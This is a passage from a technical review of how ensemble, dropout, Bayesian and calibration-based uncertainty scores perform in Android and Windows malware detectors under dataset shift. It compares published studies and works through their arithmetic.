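### Discarding the most uncertain apps

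Li and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty could identify the mistakes. For a range of thresholds, they discarded every VirusShare app whose predictive entropy was above the threshold and measured accuracy on the remaining apps.

Moving the entropy threshold hardly helped the plain networks, because they gave many of the apps an entropy of zero. The other methods gave fewer apps zero entropy. For MultimodalNN, DeepDroid and Droidetec, the ensembles improved accuracy somewhat, especially on apps with an entropy below 0.3 bits. An entropy that low means the averaged probability of malware is below about 5 percent or above about 95 percent. For DeepDrebin, dropout and the Bayesian network did much better than the ensembles.

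A rejection rule based on entropy would therefore have made the accepted verdicts more reliable for several of these detectors. It is harder to say how much work the rule would have created, because Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against the entropy threshold, not against the acceptance rate. At a threshold of 0.3 bits, one detector might keep 80 percent of its verdicts and another only 20 percent. The second could look more accurate only because it had rejected all the difficult apps.

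The experiment also doesn't directly show how much uncertainty rose, because Li and colleagues plotted entropy only for VirusShare apps, without held-out Drebin apps for comparison. The sampling methods produced higher uncertainty on the VirusShare apps than the plain networks did, but they may also have done so on familiar apps.

### Entropy and disagreement gave similar rankings

Li and colleagues used predictive entropy for these tests after comparing it with two measures of disagreement, the standard deviation of the members' probabilities and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and the ensemble's average prediction. They calculated all three scores for 2,000 randomly chosen VirusShare apps, using the ensemble and Bayesian versions of DeepDrebin, and found that the scores were closely related.

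If all members have equal weight, the average divergence is the same thing as mutual information. Writing $p_t$ for member $t$'s probability and $\bar{p}$ for the average,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[p_t\log_2\frac{p_t}{\bar{p}} + (1-p_t)\log_2\frac{1-p_t}{1-\bar{p}}\right] = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

because the terms containing $\bar{p}$ add up to the entropy of the average. The comparison therefore suggests that total uncertainty and disagreement ranked these apps in much the same order.

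One would expect this if individual members were usually confident. Suppose nine members give an app a 1 percent probability of being malware and one gives it 99 percent. The average is 10.8 percent, and predictive entropy is 0.49 bits. Each member's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so mutual information makes up most of the total, at 0.41 bits. Predictive entropy and mutual information would differ much more if all members agreed on a probability near 0.5.

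Using mutual information instead of entropy would probably have changed the results little on VirusShare. The choice might have mattered more for apps from later years, but Li and colleagues did not report that comparison. It made a large difference in detecting data from an unrelated source on Malinin and colleagues' datasets.

### Apps from later years

The second experiment used AndroZoo, a collection of apps gathered from Google Play and other markets. Li and colleagues took 12,735 malicious and 116,993 benign apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained new versions of the detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them separately on each month of 2015 and 2016. Balanced accuracy was again the better measure, this time because about 90 percent of the apps were benign, so a detector that called everything benign would have had an accuracy of 90 percent.

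The detectors performed substantially worse as the apps got newer. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes in Android and to developers updating their apps to support new services. Droidetec did particularly badly, possibly because it recognises only a limited list of functions and newer apps call functions that aren't on it.

The ensembles helped DeepDrebin, MultimodalNN and DeepDroid for the first several months, but their advantage then shrank. The Bayesian version of MultimodalNN held up best, although its balanced accuracy was only about 80 percent. The same method had hurt MultimodalNN on the VirusShare apps, so its benefit depended on the kind of dataset shift.

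For 22 of the 24 detectors, most of the later apps had low entropy, meaning low uncertainty. The exceptions were the Bayesian versions of DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN. Li and colleagues conclude that the other detectors were badly calibrated under this kind of shift, and that calibrated detectors in general cannot handle it effectively.

Higher entropy did not always lead to useful rejections. For MultimodalNN's Bayesian version, discarding high-entropy apps gave good ordinary accuracy but not necessarily good balanced accuracy. Among the apps that remained, the detector was right about most of the benign ones but wrong about many of the malicious ones, unless the threshold was close to 0.9 bits. That threshold rejects only apps whose predicted probability of malware is between about 32 and 68 percent. A stricter threshold would have rejected many correct verdicts and still accepted many malicious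 apps that the detector confidently labeled benign.

### How uncertainty can help and still fall short

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that uncertainty helps make malware detection reliable under dataset shift. They also find that calibrated detectors can't cope with shift over time. Both can be true, because rejecting uncertain verdicts can make the accepted ones more accurate without catching most of the errors.

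Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 new apps and gets 200 wrong. Its predictions have high entropy for only 100 of the apps, and 60 of those predictions are wrong.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy, rejected | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Low entropy, accepted | 760 | 140 | 16% |

High-entropy verdicts are almost four times as likely to be wrong as low-entropy ones, and rejecting the high-entropy verdicts raises accuracy from 80 to 84 percent. But 140 of the 200 errors are still among the accepted verdicts. In this example, entropy is useful for deciding which apps an analyst should look at first, but low entropy doesn't make a verdict safe to accept.

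The detectors also differed widely. The abstract's conclusion fits the plain networks much less well than the Bayesian version of DeepDrebin, which did well on VirusShare and was among the better detectors on later apps. Li and colleagues qualify the claim in their introduction, saying that uncertainty helps "to some extent" and that defenders should only trust verdicts with an uncertainty below some threshold.

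Performance fell on the later apps while entropy stayed low on most of them, so the detector was confident in many of its new mistakes. Low entropy alone would not be a failure, because most of the later apps were benign and many probably resembled apps from 2014. A good detector would have been confident about those too.

The conference slides of Li and colleagues state that uncertainty grew over time, but this probably refers to the Brier score and negative log-likelihood, which both rose during 2015 and 2016. The slides list these as ways of measuring uncertainty when the true labels are known. Both measure how far the detector's probabilities were from the truth, rather than how much doubt it expressed. For example, if a detector gives a malicious app a 1 percent probability of being malware, the squared error that is averaged into the Brier score is 0.98, but the entropy is only 0.08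 bits. A rejection rule has to work before the true labels arrive, so it can use the entropy but not the Brier score.

Li and colleagues also tested the detectors on malware altered to evade detection, where uncertainty proved much less useful.

### Newer tests without deep ensembles

Three more recent projects used uncertainty scores on newer apps. *DRMD* used them to decide which apps to reject. In *ALPHA* (2026), Han, Wang and colleagues used them to choose apps for analysts to label, so that the detector could learn from the labeled apps. Herzog and colleagues built AURORA, a framework for testing whether a detector's confidence stays reliable over time.

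| Project | Uncertainty score | Comparison with an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| *DRMD* | Described only as "uncertainty-based" | None |
| Han and colleagues | Probability that two random classifiers disagree | 20 classifiers trained on resampled data |
| Herzog and colleagues | Sixteen combinations of detector and score, many using the class probability | A random forest, but no deep ensemble |

None of them tested a deep ensemble of neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout or a Bayesian neural network. Their results show how other uncertainty scores behave on apps from 2019 onwards, but not whether the methods that Li and colleagues tested would do better on those apps.

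### Rejecting a fixed number of apps each month

*DRMD* describes a detector trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct verdicts and penalizes it for wrong ones. The rewards and penalties are larger for malware, because it is rarer, and for more recent training apps, because they are more like the apps the detector will classify in use.

The researchers tested it on two collections of apps, one from 2014 to 2018 and the other from 2021 to 2023, training on the first year of each and testing on the later ones. The two feature sets were the 10,000-item version of Drebin's list and Ramda, a list of 379 permissions, calls to sensitive Android functions, and intent actions (types of message that apps and the system exchange). At the end of each month, they rejected the 50, 100, 200 or 400 most uncertain apps. The collections average about 4,400 apps a month, so 400 is roughly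 9 percent.

The researchers ran the same test on three other detectors: the original Drebin classifier, DeepDrebin, and a version of the new network trained in the usual way. The table compares the new detector with the best of the three. Each score is the average F1 over the test period without retraining, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Apps and features | DRMD, no rejection | DRMD, 400 rejected | Best other, no rejection | Best other, 400 rejected |
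|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023, Drebin | 60.8 | 74.9 | 64.5 | 68.8 |
| 2021–2023, Ramda | 44.4 | 51.5 | 33.9 | 14.3 |
| 2014–2018, Drebin | 58.0 | 62.7 | 52.7 | 50.1 |
| 2014–2018, Ramda | 49.7 | 55.0 | 41.1 | 35.9 |

Rejecting uncertain apps improved the new detector's score in all four cases. But it lowered the best score among the other detectors in three of the four, once from 33.9 to 14.3. This is probably because many of the rejected apps were malware that the detectors had correctly identified.

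In another version, the detector can reject an app instead of giving a verdict. During training, it receives a small reward for rejecting an app that it would have got wrong. If it rejects an app that it would have got right, it receives a penalty ten times as large as the reward it gave up. The detector learns from its own errors which apps to reject, without a separate uncertainty score.

On the 2021–2023 apps with Drebin features, this version scored 67.4 while rejecting an average of 53 apps a month, compared with 62.9 for rejecting the 50 most uncertain apps a month. The advantage disappeared on the 2014–2018 apps, where the learned rule scored 61.1 while rejecting about 242 apps a month and ranking by uncertainty scored 61.3 while rejecting 200. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

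### Choosing which apps to label

Han and colleagues based their method on PAC-Bayesian theory, which puts upper limits on the average error of classifiers drawn at random from a distribution. For test data that differs from the training data, they use a limit of the form

$$\text{test error} \le 2\eta + d + 2\beta\sqrt{e} + R$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of test data outside the region covered by the training data, and $d$ is how often two random classifiers disagree on the test data. The term $\beta$ measures how differently the training and test data are distributed within the region they share. The term $e$ is how often two random classifiers both misclassify the same training example, and $R$ is a penalty that limits how far training can move the distribution of classifiers from its starting point.

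The formula has separate terms for unfamiliar apps and for disagreement because classifiers can agree about an app unlike any they have seen. Han and colleagues therefore use two methods to choose apps. One estimates how densely the training apps are packed around each new app and flags those in sparse regions. The other measures disagreement. If a share $q$ of the random classifiers would call an app malicious, the probability that two of them disagree is

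$$d(x) = 2q(1-q)$$

This is 0.5 when the classifiers are evenly split, 0.18 when 90 percent agree, and 0 when all agree.

Like Drebin, their detector is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, a formula gives $q$ directly, without training an ensemble. In the simplest case, where the weights vary independently and by the same amount $\sigma$,

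$$q = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar{w}\cdot x}{\sigma\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average set of weights and $\Phi$ converts a number to a probability between 0 and 1. The result depends on how close the app is to the boundary between malicious and benign, relative to the size of its feature values. It doesn't depend on whether the training data contained similar apps. An app from a new malware family can therefore have a low disagreement score if its features place it well on the benign side.

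Han and colleagues describe two apps from the lockscreen malware family that the detector mistook for benign ones. The apps had identical features, except that one also called a function for playing media. In the training data, fewer than 1 percent of apps with that function were malicious. The disagreement score was 0.475 for the app without the function and 0.310 for the app with it, so this one feature made the detector more confident in a wrong verdict. These scores mean that about 39 percent of the random classifiers recognised the first app as malware, but only about 19 percent recognised the second.

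The density test flagged both apps. An analyst labelled the first one, and after retraining the detector classified both as malware. Neither test flagged a third lockscreen app, which lay in a dense region and had a disagreement score of only 0.266. The detector classified it as benign before and after retraining.

The density test did generally respond to new families. In a dataset that Han and colleagues modified to contain many of them, it flagged a larger share of apps from unseen families than from known ones in every test year, by 32 to 48 percentage points.

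They compared the whole method with a simpler rule that labels the apps whose probability of malware is closest to 0.5. On AndroZoo apps from 2019 to 2021, with Drebin features and 50 labels a month, their method had an F1 of 64.6 and missed 47 percent of malware, while the simpler rule had an F1 of 53.6 and missed 59 percent. On a dataset with less drift, covering 2012 to 2018, the simpler rule did slightly better, with an F1 of 88.2 against 87.1. The advantage on the AndroZoo apps also shrank when a neural network had first learned a better representation of the apps. F1 was 70.0 for their method and 68.4 for the simpler rule, and their method's results varied by about 5 points between runs.

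Disagreement between classifiers contributed little to the improvement. In an experiment with Drebin features and 50 labels a month, the full method had an F1 of 65.7. Removing the disagreement score lowered it to 64.9, while removing the density test, which looks for unfamiliar apps directly, lowered it to 54.7. Removing the final step, which gives more weight to training apps that resemble current ones, lowered it to 49.6.

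Han and colleagues also replaced their formula with an actual ensemble of 20 classifiers, each trained on a random resample of the data. With Drebin features and 200 labels a month, F1 was 70.6 with either method. The ensemble missed 37.0 percent of malware instead of 40.3 percent, but wrongly flagged 0.98 percent of benign apps instead of 0.43 percent. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on resampled data made their neural networks worse, so a deep ensemble might give different results.

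All of these tests concern labelling, where the aim is to find apps that help the detector classify many others. An app can do that even if the detector's verdict on that app is unlikely to be wrong, which would give no reason to reject it. The improvement in F1 came from retraining, so it doesn't show how well the scores would work in a rejection rule.

### Does uncertainty keep identifying errors?

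Herzog and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained ten kinds of detector on 67,953 apps from 2021 and retrained them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. Over the 30-month test, they measured how well each of sixteen combinations of detector and score identified errors. The score was usually based on the higher of the two class probabilities for neural networks, and on the distance from the boundary for linear classifiers. Four combinations used a conformal method.

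All sixteen combinations did better than chance at finding errors, but none did well. Reviewing the 400 most uncertain apps each month would have covered between 17 and 31 percent of that month's errors, depending on the combination, compared with about 12 percent for 400 apps chosen at random. DeepDrebin's class probability was among the best, at 30.3 percent.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it was the closest thing to a deep ensemble in the test. It found 29.6 percent of its errors, slightly less than DeepDrebin did with a single network. Because the two are different types of model, the comparison doesn't show what averaging several copies of DeepDrebin would achieve.

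Some detectors were least reliable when they were most confident. The detector from *DRMD* had the highest F1 and found the largest share of its own errors, 30.6 percent. Yet of the 1 percent of verdicts it was most confident in, 13 percent were wrong, compared with typically about 8 percent of all its verdicts. A rule that rejects the least confident verdicts would accept those errors even if it rejected half of all apps.

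The scores also became less informative over time. Herzog and colleagues tracked the probability that a wrong verdict has a higher uncertainty score than a right one. That probability fell between the first six months and the last six, from 0.72 to 0.65 for DeepDrebin, from 0.72 to 0.64 for the random forest and from 0.74 to 0.62 for the detector from *DRMD*. It trended downward for 13 of the 16 combinations, despite the monthly retraining.

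*MalCertain* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a network's uncertainty to find and correct its likely mistakes instead of rejecting its verdicts. When Herzog and colleagues tested this system, its F1 still fell by about 1.3 percentage points a month and was the second lowest of the ten detectors.

Finding more errors did not guarantee a better result from rejection either. Herzog and colleagues tested two uncertainty scores on HCC, a network that learns to place apps from the same malware family close together, while keeping its verdicts the same. The class probability put 27.4 percent of the errors among the 400 most uncertain apps, but using it for rejection lowered F1 by 13.3 points because it also removed too many correct detections. A score based on how badly an app fitted in with its nearest neighbours in the training data put only 17.2 percent of the errors there, but raised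 F1 by 4.1 points.

The results were better on three older datasets, where rejection raised DeepDrebin's F1 in every test. But a detector's uncertainty could become less useful even as the detector improved. On the AndroZoo apps, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by about 1.8 points a month, while the probability that a wrong verdict was more uncertain than a right one fell from 0.76 to 0.46. By the end, rejecting the most uncertain apps would have been slightly worse at finding errors than rejecting apps at random.

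## Does uncertainty flag new malware families and likely errors in Windows programs?

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether Windows programs with high uncertainty came from new malware families, which Li and colleagues did not check for the Android apps with high entropy. Nguyen and colleagues also compared uncertainty on right and wrong verdicts, and used it to adjust a detector's malware score.

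### Five models and two collections

EMBER2018 contains 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, with equal numbers of malicious and benign files in each set. All the test files first appeared after the training files, so the test includes drift. The security company Sophos released the other collection, SOREL-20M. It has 20 million files, including a test set of about 1.36 million malicious and 2.83 million benign files.

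| Collection | Model | Input | Predictions per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2018 | MalConv, a neural network | The program's raw bytes | 16 dropout passes |
| EMBER2018 | Logistic regression | Presence or absence of 94,225 eight-byte sequences | 16 dropout passes |
| EMBER2018 | LightGBM, a boosted-tree model | 2,381 features | 16 models |
| SOREL-20M | Neural network | The same 2,381 features | 5 models |
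| SOREL-20M | LightGBM | The same 2,381 features | 5 models |

The models within each ensemble differ only in their random seeds, so the five networks that Sophos had already trained and published form a deep ensemble.

Averaging five networks helped most when false alarms had to be very rare. It raised accuracy from 98.56 percent for a typical single network to 98.81 percent. But at a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent, or one false alarm per 100,000 benign files, it raised the share of malware caught from about 69 percent to about 80 percent.

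### Uncertainty on errors and new families

Nguyen and colleagues plotted how uncertainty was distributed among right and wrong verdicts. For all five models, uncertainty was mostly high for wrong verdicts and mostly low for right ones. The researchers suggest that analysts look at the most uncertain files first.

The plots don't show how many errors a given threshold would catch. Yumlembam and colleagues also object that there was no comparison with a plain probability threshold. A single model's verdicts are usually least reliable when its predicted probability is near 0.5, so such a threshold might have identified many of the same errors.

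Nguyen and colleagues found 363 files in the EMBER2018 test set from malware families that were not in the training set. With MalConv and LightGBM, most of these files had high uncertainty, while most malware from known families had low uncertainty. Logistic regression mostly showed no such difference.

They attribute this to the simplicity of logistic regression, which limits how much its predictions can disagree. The model adds up one weighted contribution per byte sequence, and dropout only removes some of them. If a file contains 50 of the listed sequences and each adds 0.1 to the total, switching off a random 10 percent usually leaves a total between 4.1 and 4.9, so the probability of malware stays between about 0.98 and 0.99. If half the contributions are negative, the total is near 0 and the probability mostly stays between 0.4 and 0.6. A file with none of the listed sequences gets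 the same answer in every pass, however unfamiliar it is.

In a network with several layers, switching off one unit also changes the input to later units, so a small change can have a larger effect. Training several logistic regressions from different random starting points wouldn't help much either, because with the usual penalty on large weights, training has a single best solution and all the copies would end up close to it.

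### How many known files would an alarm catch?

Each curve in a distribution plot shows the share of files at each level of uncertainty, not the number. The test set contains nearly 100,000 other malicious files, so 1 percent of them is almost three times the 363 files from new families. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many known files would exceed a threshold that catches most of the new ones. They also don't report how many of the 363 files the detectors misclassified, so some of the highly uncertain verdicts may have been correct.

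A sample of 363 is large enough to show a big difference between two distributions. But files from the same family tend to resemble one another, so the result may depend on a few large families. Also, the family labels come from the names antivirus products give to files, and a new name does not always mean a new kind of program.

In *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) measured how well uncertainty distinguishes new malware families from other files. They ran MalConv 32 times per file with dropout and calculated predictive entropy, mutual information and the highest class probability. They then trained a second, small classifier to tell the two groups apart from these three scores, using 100 examples of each group.

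As the second classifier, logistic regression ranked a randomly chosen new-family file above a randomly chosen other file 79 percent of the time, and a random forest did so 76 percent of the time. Logistic regression recognised 70 percent of the new-family files and the random forest recognised 74 percent, but there is no figure for how many known files each flagged.

As a rough estimate, if the scores for new-family files and known files followed bell curves of equal width, a ranking figure of 79 percent would mean that catching 70 percent of the new-family files also flags about 27 percent of the known ones. On the full test set, that would flag more than 50,000 known files to catch about 250 new ones. The scores could help an analyst who is already choosing among suspicious files, but they would flag too many known files to be a good alarm for new families.

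Even this result required 100 examples from new families, which a security team might not have. With only 25 examples, logistic regression recognised 65 percent of the new-family files. The researchers also split the files at random, so files from the same new family could appear in both the training and test data of the second classifier.

Nguyen, Lu and colleagues then compared the network's internal values across dropout passes, since each pass gives every layer a slightly different list of values for the same file. For each layer, they used cosine distance to measure the largest angle between any two lists, and added the result to the other scores. They chose an angle because unfamiliar inputs can produce smaller values. This also shrinks the ordinary distance between lists, which can make the verdict on an unfamiliar file look more certain than the verdict on a familiar one.

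The extra scores raised the random forest's ranking figure for new families only from 76 to 79 percent. They helped more on malware from a Brazilian financial institution, raising the figure from 72 to 84 percent. Those files, all first seen before 2012, differed from the training data in both source and age. MalConv's internal values evidently contained signs of these differences that its final probabilities did not.

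### Using uncertainty to adjust the malware score

Nguyen and colleagues also used uncertainty to change verdicts instead of rejecting them. Their simplest formula adds two weighted terms to the ensemble's average probability $\bar{p}$:

$$s = \bar{p} + \alpha_1 u_{\text{epis}} + \alpha_2 u_{\text{alea}}$$

Here $u_{\text{epis}}$ is mutual information and $u_{\text{alea}}$ is expected entropy. The detector flags the file if $s$ exceeds a threshold.

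Suppose all five members give one file a probability of 0.9. For another file, four members give 0.99 and one gives 0.54, so the average is also 0.9. Mutual information is 0 for the first file and about 0.21 bits for the second. With $\alpha_1 = -0.2$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the first file keeps its score of 0.9 and the second drops to 0.86. A threshold of 0.88 on this score would flag only the first file, whereas no threshold on the average could separate the two.

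The formula can make this distinction only if its two terms have different weights. Mutual information and expected entropy add up to predictive entropy, which depends only on $\bar{p}$, so with equal weights, two files with the same average would always get the same adjusted score.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried a version that puts each uncertainty inside an exponential function, and another with separate weights for high and low probabilities. They chose the weights to catch as much malware as possible at a target false-positive rate.

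### Why the threshold needs separate data

The weights and the threshold have to come from validation data, a set of labelled files kept apart from training and testing. Choosing them on the test files, a practice Nguyen and colleagues criticise in earlier studies, would hide how far the detector exceeds its target false-positive rate on new files.

EMBER2018 has no validation set, so Nguyen and colleagues used cross-validation, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the training files and validating on the remaining fifth. Their target was to wrongly flag 1 percent of files, and they aimed for 0.9 percent on the validation data to leave a margin. The LightGBM ensemble still wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of the later test files.

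Very low targets also require a lot of data. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an estimate is unlikely to be accurate if the target rate multiplied by the number of test files is below 100. Their lowest target, 0.001 percent, gives a product of only 42 on the Sophos test set. At that target, the neural ensemble raised about 12 false alarms without the adjustment and 15 with the linear formula. Counts this small are weak evidence about which rule is better.

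### How much the adjustment helped

To compare the rules, Nguyen and colleagues used a combined score that subtracts a penalty for exceeding the target false-positive rate $T$:

$$C = \text{TPR} - \frac{\max(\text{FPR} - T,\, 0)}{T}$$

TPR is the share of malware caught and FPR is the share of benign files wrongly flagged. The table shows the Sophos results for a target of 0.1 percent.

| Ensemble and rule | Malware caught | Benign files flagged | Combined score |
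|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, average only | 52.6% | 0.149% | 0.03 |
| LightGBM, linear formula | 53.2% | 0.109% | 0.44 |
| LightGBM, exponential formula | 53.4% | 0.097% | 0.53 |
| Neural networks, average only | 94.4% | 0.097% | 0.94 |
| Neural networks, linear formula | 94.7% | 0.095% | 0.95 |
| Neural networks, exponential formula | 94.5% | 0.102% | 0.92 |

Most of the jump from 0.03 to 0.53 came from bringing false alarms back under the target. The detector still improved, raising a third fewer false alarms (down from about 4,230 to about 2,750) while the share of malware it caught rose by less than one percentage point.

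The neural ensemble already met the target, so the formulas could improve it little. The exponential formula slightly lowered its combined score by pushing false alarms just over the limit. At the 0.001 percent target, detection rose from 69 to 80 percent, also almost entirely because of averaging. The unadjusted ensemble caught 80.2 percent, and the best formula raised this to 80.5 percent.

Results on EMBER2018 were similarly mixed. At a target false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the best formula raised LightGBM's combined score from 0.15 to 0.31, but the false alarm rate still exceeded the target and detection fell slightly. MalConv's score rose only from 0.500 to 0.502. Across all the models and targets, each formula's improvement was statistically significant.

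A detector that uses an adjusted score still gives every file a verdict. If the learned weights lower the scores of uncertain files, some unfamiliar malware will be classified as benign. A rejection rule would have sent those files for further examination.

### Sending uncertain programs to a sandbox

In *Minimizing Compute Costs*, Nguyen, Zak and colleagues tested such a rejection rule on EMBER2018. MalConv first examined each file with 16 dropout passes, which took about 0.02 seconds. If predictive entropy was above a threshold, the file went to a sandbox for almost nine minutes, and a second model classified it by its behaviour. The researchers set the threshold on files from November 2018 and tested it on files from December.

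The rule sent 13.2 percent of files to the sandbox. It was about as accurate as running both models on every file and averaging their predictions, which would have taken about a year more computing time. Uncertainty therefore helped identify many of the files on which the second model's prediction was useful. However, the test covered only one month after the validation period. The rule also always used the entropy from dropout, and a threshold on a single network's probability might have worked as well.

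Malware can also hide its behaviour in a sandbox, for example by waiting several days before doing anything. Nguyen, Zak and colleagues therefore trained another version of MalConv to also predict whether the sandbox model would be right about a file. This version used the sandbox only when it was uncertain and predicted that the sandbox model would be right. It sent 17.3 percent of files to the sandbox and was more accurate than averaging both models on every file.

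The system in *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (Iqbal, Asif and colleagues, 2026) also ran slower tests only on doubtful files. It began with static analysis and continued to a sandbox, and then to an examination of the computer's memory, if confidence was low, entropy was high or its specialised models disagreed. Static analysis alone settled 58 percent of files. The system was 94.1 percent accurate, compared with 91.3 percent for static analysis alone and 94.0 percent for running all three stages on every file. Combining only static and sandbox analysis on every file did better, at 96.5 percent, because the memory evidence made the verdicts slightly worse.

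### Newer Windows files

EMBER2018 is now eight years old. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer collection of 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024, most of them Windows programs. Its test set includes 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training set, more than seven times as many such files as in EMBER2018.

Joyce and colleagues tested a single LightGBM model on these files and all the benign test files. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between false alarms and missed malware and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The area was 0.90 for the new families and 0.997 for the full test set. The new-family test had 112 benign files for every malicious one, while the full test set had equal numbers of each. That imbalance alone would lower the score, so the drop overstates how much harder the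 new families were to detect.

Joyce and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, and no one appears to have published a test of ensemble uncertainty on EMBER2024. Someone could run one by training several LightGBM models with different seeds and counting how many known files the ensemble must reject to catch most of the 2,709 new ones. Yumlembam and colleagues compared ensembles with conformal methods on other Windows collections, including packed programs and the 2020 collection BODMAS.

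### Disagreement among language-model agents

*Quantifiable Uncertainty* (Karbab, 2026) presents MAGMA, a system that measures disagreement among copies of a language model. MAGMA translates a program into assembly instructions and readable code, selects up to five complex functions, and finds similar functions in a library of labelled programs. Five copies of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, then receive the same evidence, and each votes malicious or benign. The copies have identical weights but produce different analyses because their outputs are randomly sampled.

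MAGMA's uncertainty score is the entropy of the votes. It is 0 if all five votes agree, 0.72 bits if they split four to one, and 0.97 bits if they split three to two. By default, the system rejects a file if the score is at least 0.80. It can also reject a file whose evidence is neither clearly malicious nor clearly benign.

Karbab collected 24,120 benign and 16,694 malicious programs, the latter from 17 families, and kept a fifth of them for testing.

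| Method | Accuracy | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
| MAGMA, five agents | 98.4% | 42 seconds |
| ResNeXt+, which classifies an image of the file | 97.2% | 0.8 seconds |
| Similar functions only, without a language model | 95.8% | 4.5 seconds |
| MalConv | 94.2% | 0.3 seconds |

Vote entropy averaged 0.12 to 0.14 bits on correct verdicts and 0.82 to 0.86 on wrong ones, so disagreement was a strong sign of error in this test. At the default threshold, the system rejected 4.2 percent of files.

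Some of the results are hard to reconcile. With five votes, thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95 should reject the same files, those with a three-to-two split. Yet Karbab reports a rejection rate of 4.2 percent at 0.80 and only 0.5 percent at "0.95 or more", which makes sense only if the higher threshold was actually above 0.97. The wrong verdicts also have a higher average entropy than a four-to-one split, so they must include files that the default rule would reject. It is therefore unclear whether the 98.4 percent covers all files or only the accepted ones.

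The difference matters because the other detectors could not reject files. If ResNeXt+ could reject 4.2 percent of files, and those included half of its errors, its accuracy on the rest would rise from 97.2 to about 98.5 percent.

Karbab did not test a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or a Bayesian neural network, arguing that they need too much computation for raw programs. But in tests by Nguyen, Zak and colleagues, 16 dropout passes through MalConv took about 0.02 seconds per file, roughly 1/2,000 of the time MAGMA takes. Karbab also did not report separate results for malware families missing from the library. All five agents receive the same retrieved functions, so if these make a new program look harmless, the agents may all give the same wrong verdict.

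## Does calibrating on past data keep the scores reliable after a shift?

Calibrating a finished detector takes much less computation than using an ensemble or Bayesian network, which needs extra training or several passes per file. The developer compares the detector's probabilities on validation files with the true labels, then fits a correction to apply to later files. Because the correction is fitted to the validation files, it may not suit files from another source or a later year. It also may not change which verdicts a rejection rule discards.

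### Two ways to correct a probability

*Temperature scaling* divides the detector's total $a$, also called the logit, by a positive number $\tau$, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid function:

$$p_\tau = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest error on the validation files, measured by negative log-likelihood (explained below).

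*Isotonic regression* doesn't assume a particular formula. It sorts $n$ validation files by their raw scores $s_1 \le \dots \le s_n$ and finds the function $f$ that comes closest to the labels without ever decreasing:

$$\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - f(s_i)\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(s_1) \le \dots \le f(s_n)$$

Suppose five files, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third labels are out of order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The result is a step function, so files on the same step get the same probability even if their raw scores differ.

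### Measuring calibration

The *negative log-likelihood* is the average penalty

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\log_2 p_i + (1-y_i)\log_2(1-p_i)\right]$$

The log loss for a file is always 1 bit if the detector gives it a 0.5 probability of being malware. For a malicious file, the loss is 6.6 bits if that probability is 1 percent and 13.3 bits if it is 0.01 percent. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) caution in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that log loss can put too much weight on extreme probabilities. The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, which is never more than 1 for a file.

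*Expected calibration error* sorts the files into $S$ buckets by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bucket with the share of malware there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\left|\,\text{share of malware in } B_s - \text{average } p \text{ in } B_s\,\right|$$

All three measures average over files, so when malware is rare they mostly reflect the benign ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are malicious. A detector gives every benign file a 0.001 probability of being malicious, and it gives half the malicious files 0.999 and the other half 0.001. It misses 50 malicious files and gives each of them a 99.9% probability of being benign.

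| Measure | Ordinary version | Both classes weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.05 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Brier score | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The ordinary scores look excellent, but the balanced scores are no better than those of a detector that predicts 0.5 for every file. Li and colleagues proposed the balanced scores, which average within each class, then across the two classes. On the held-out Drebin apps, the plain DeepDrebin network had a log-likelihood loss of 0.100 and a balanced loss of 0.329. These figures imply an average loss of about 0.63 for malicious apps and 0.03 for benign ones.

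They also tried an unweighted calibration error, which counts every bucket equally. DeepDrebin had a lower ordinary error than DeepDroid (0.006 against 0.009) but a higher unweighted one (0.104 against 0.059). One weakness of the unweighted error is that a bucket with a handful of files counts as much as one with thousands. It also misses the problem in the example above, where the 50 missed files share a bucket with 9,900 benign ones and the error is only 0.003.

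### Why one temperature leaves the rejected files unchanged

For a single network with two classes, the confidence in a verdict is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. It depends only on the size of the logit, not its sign:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|a|}}, \qquad c_\tau = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|a|/\tau}}$$

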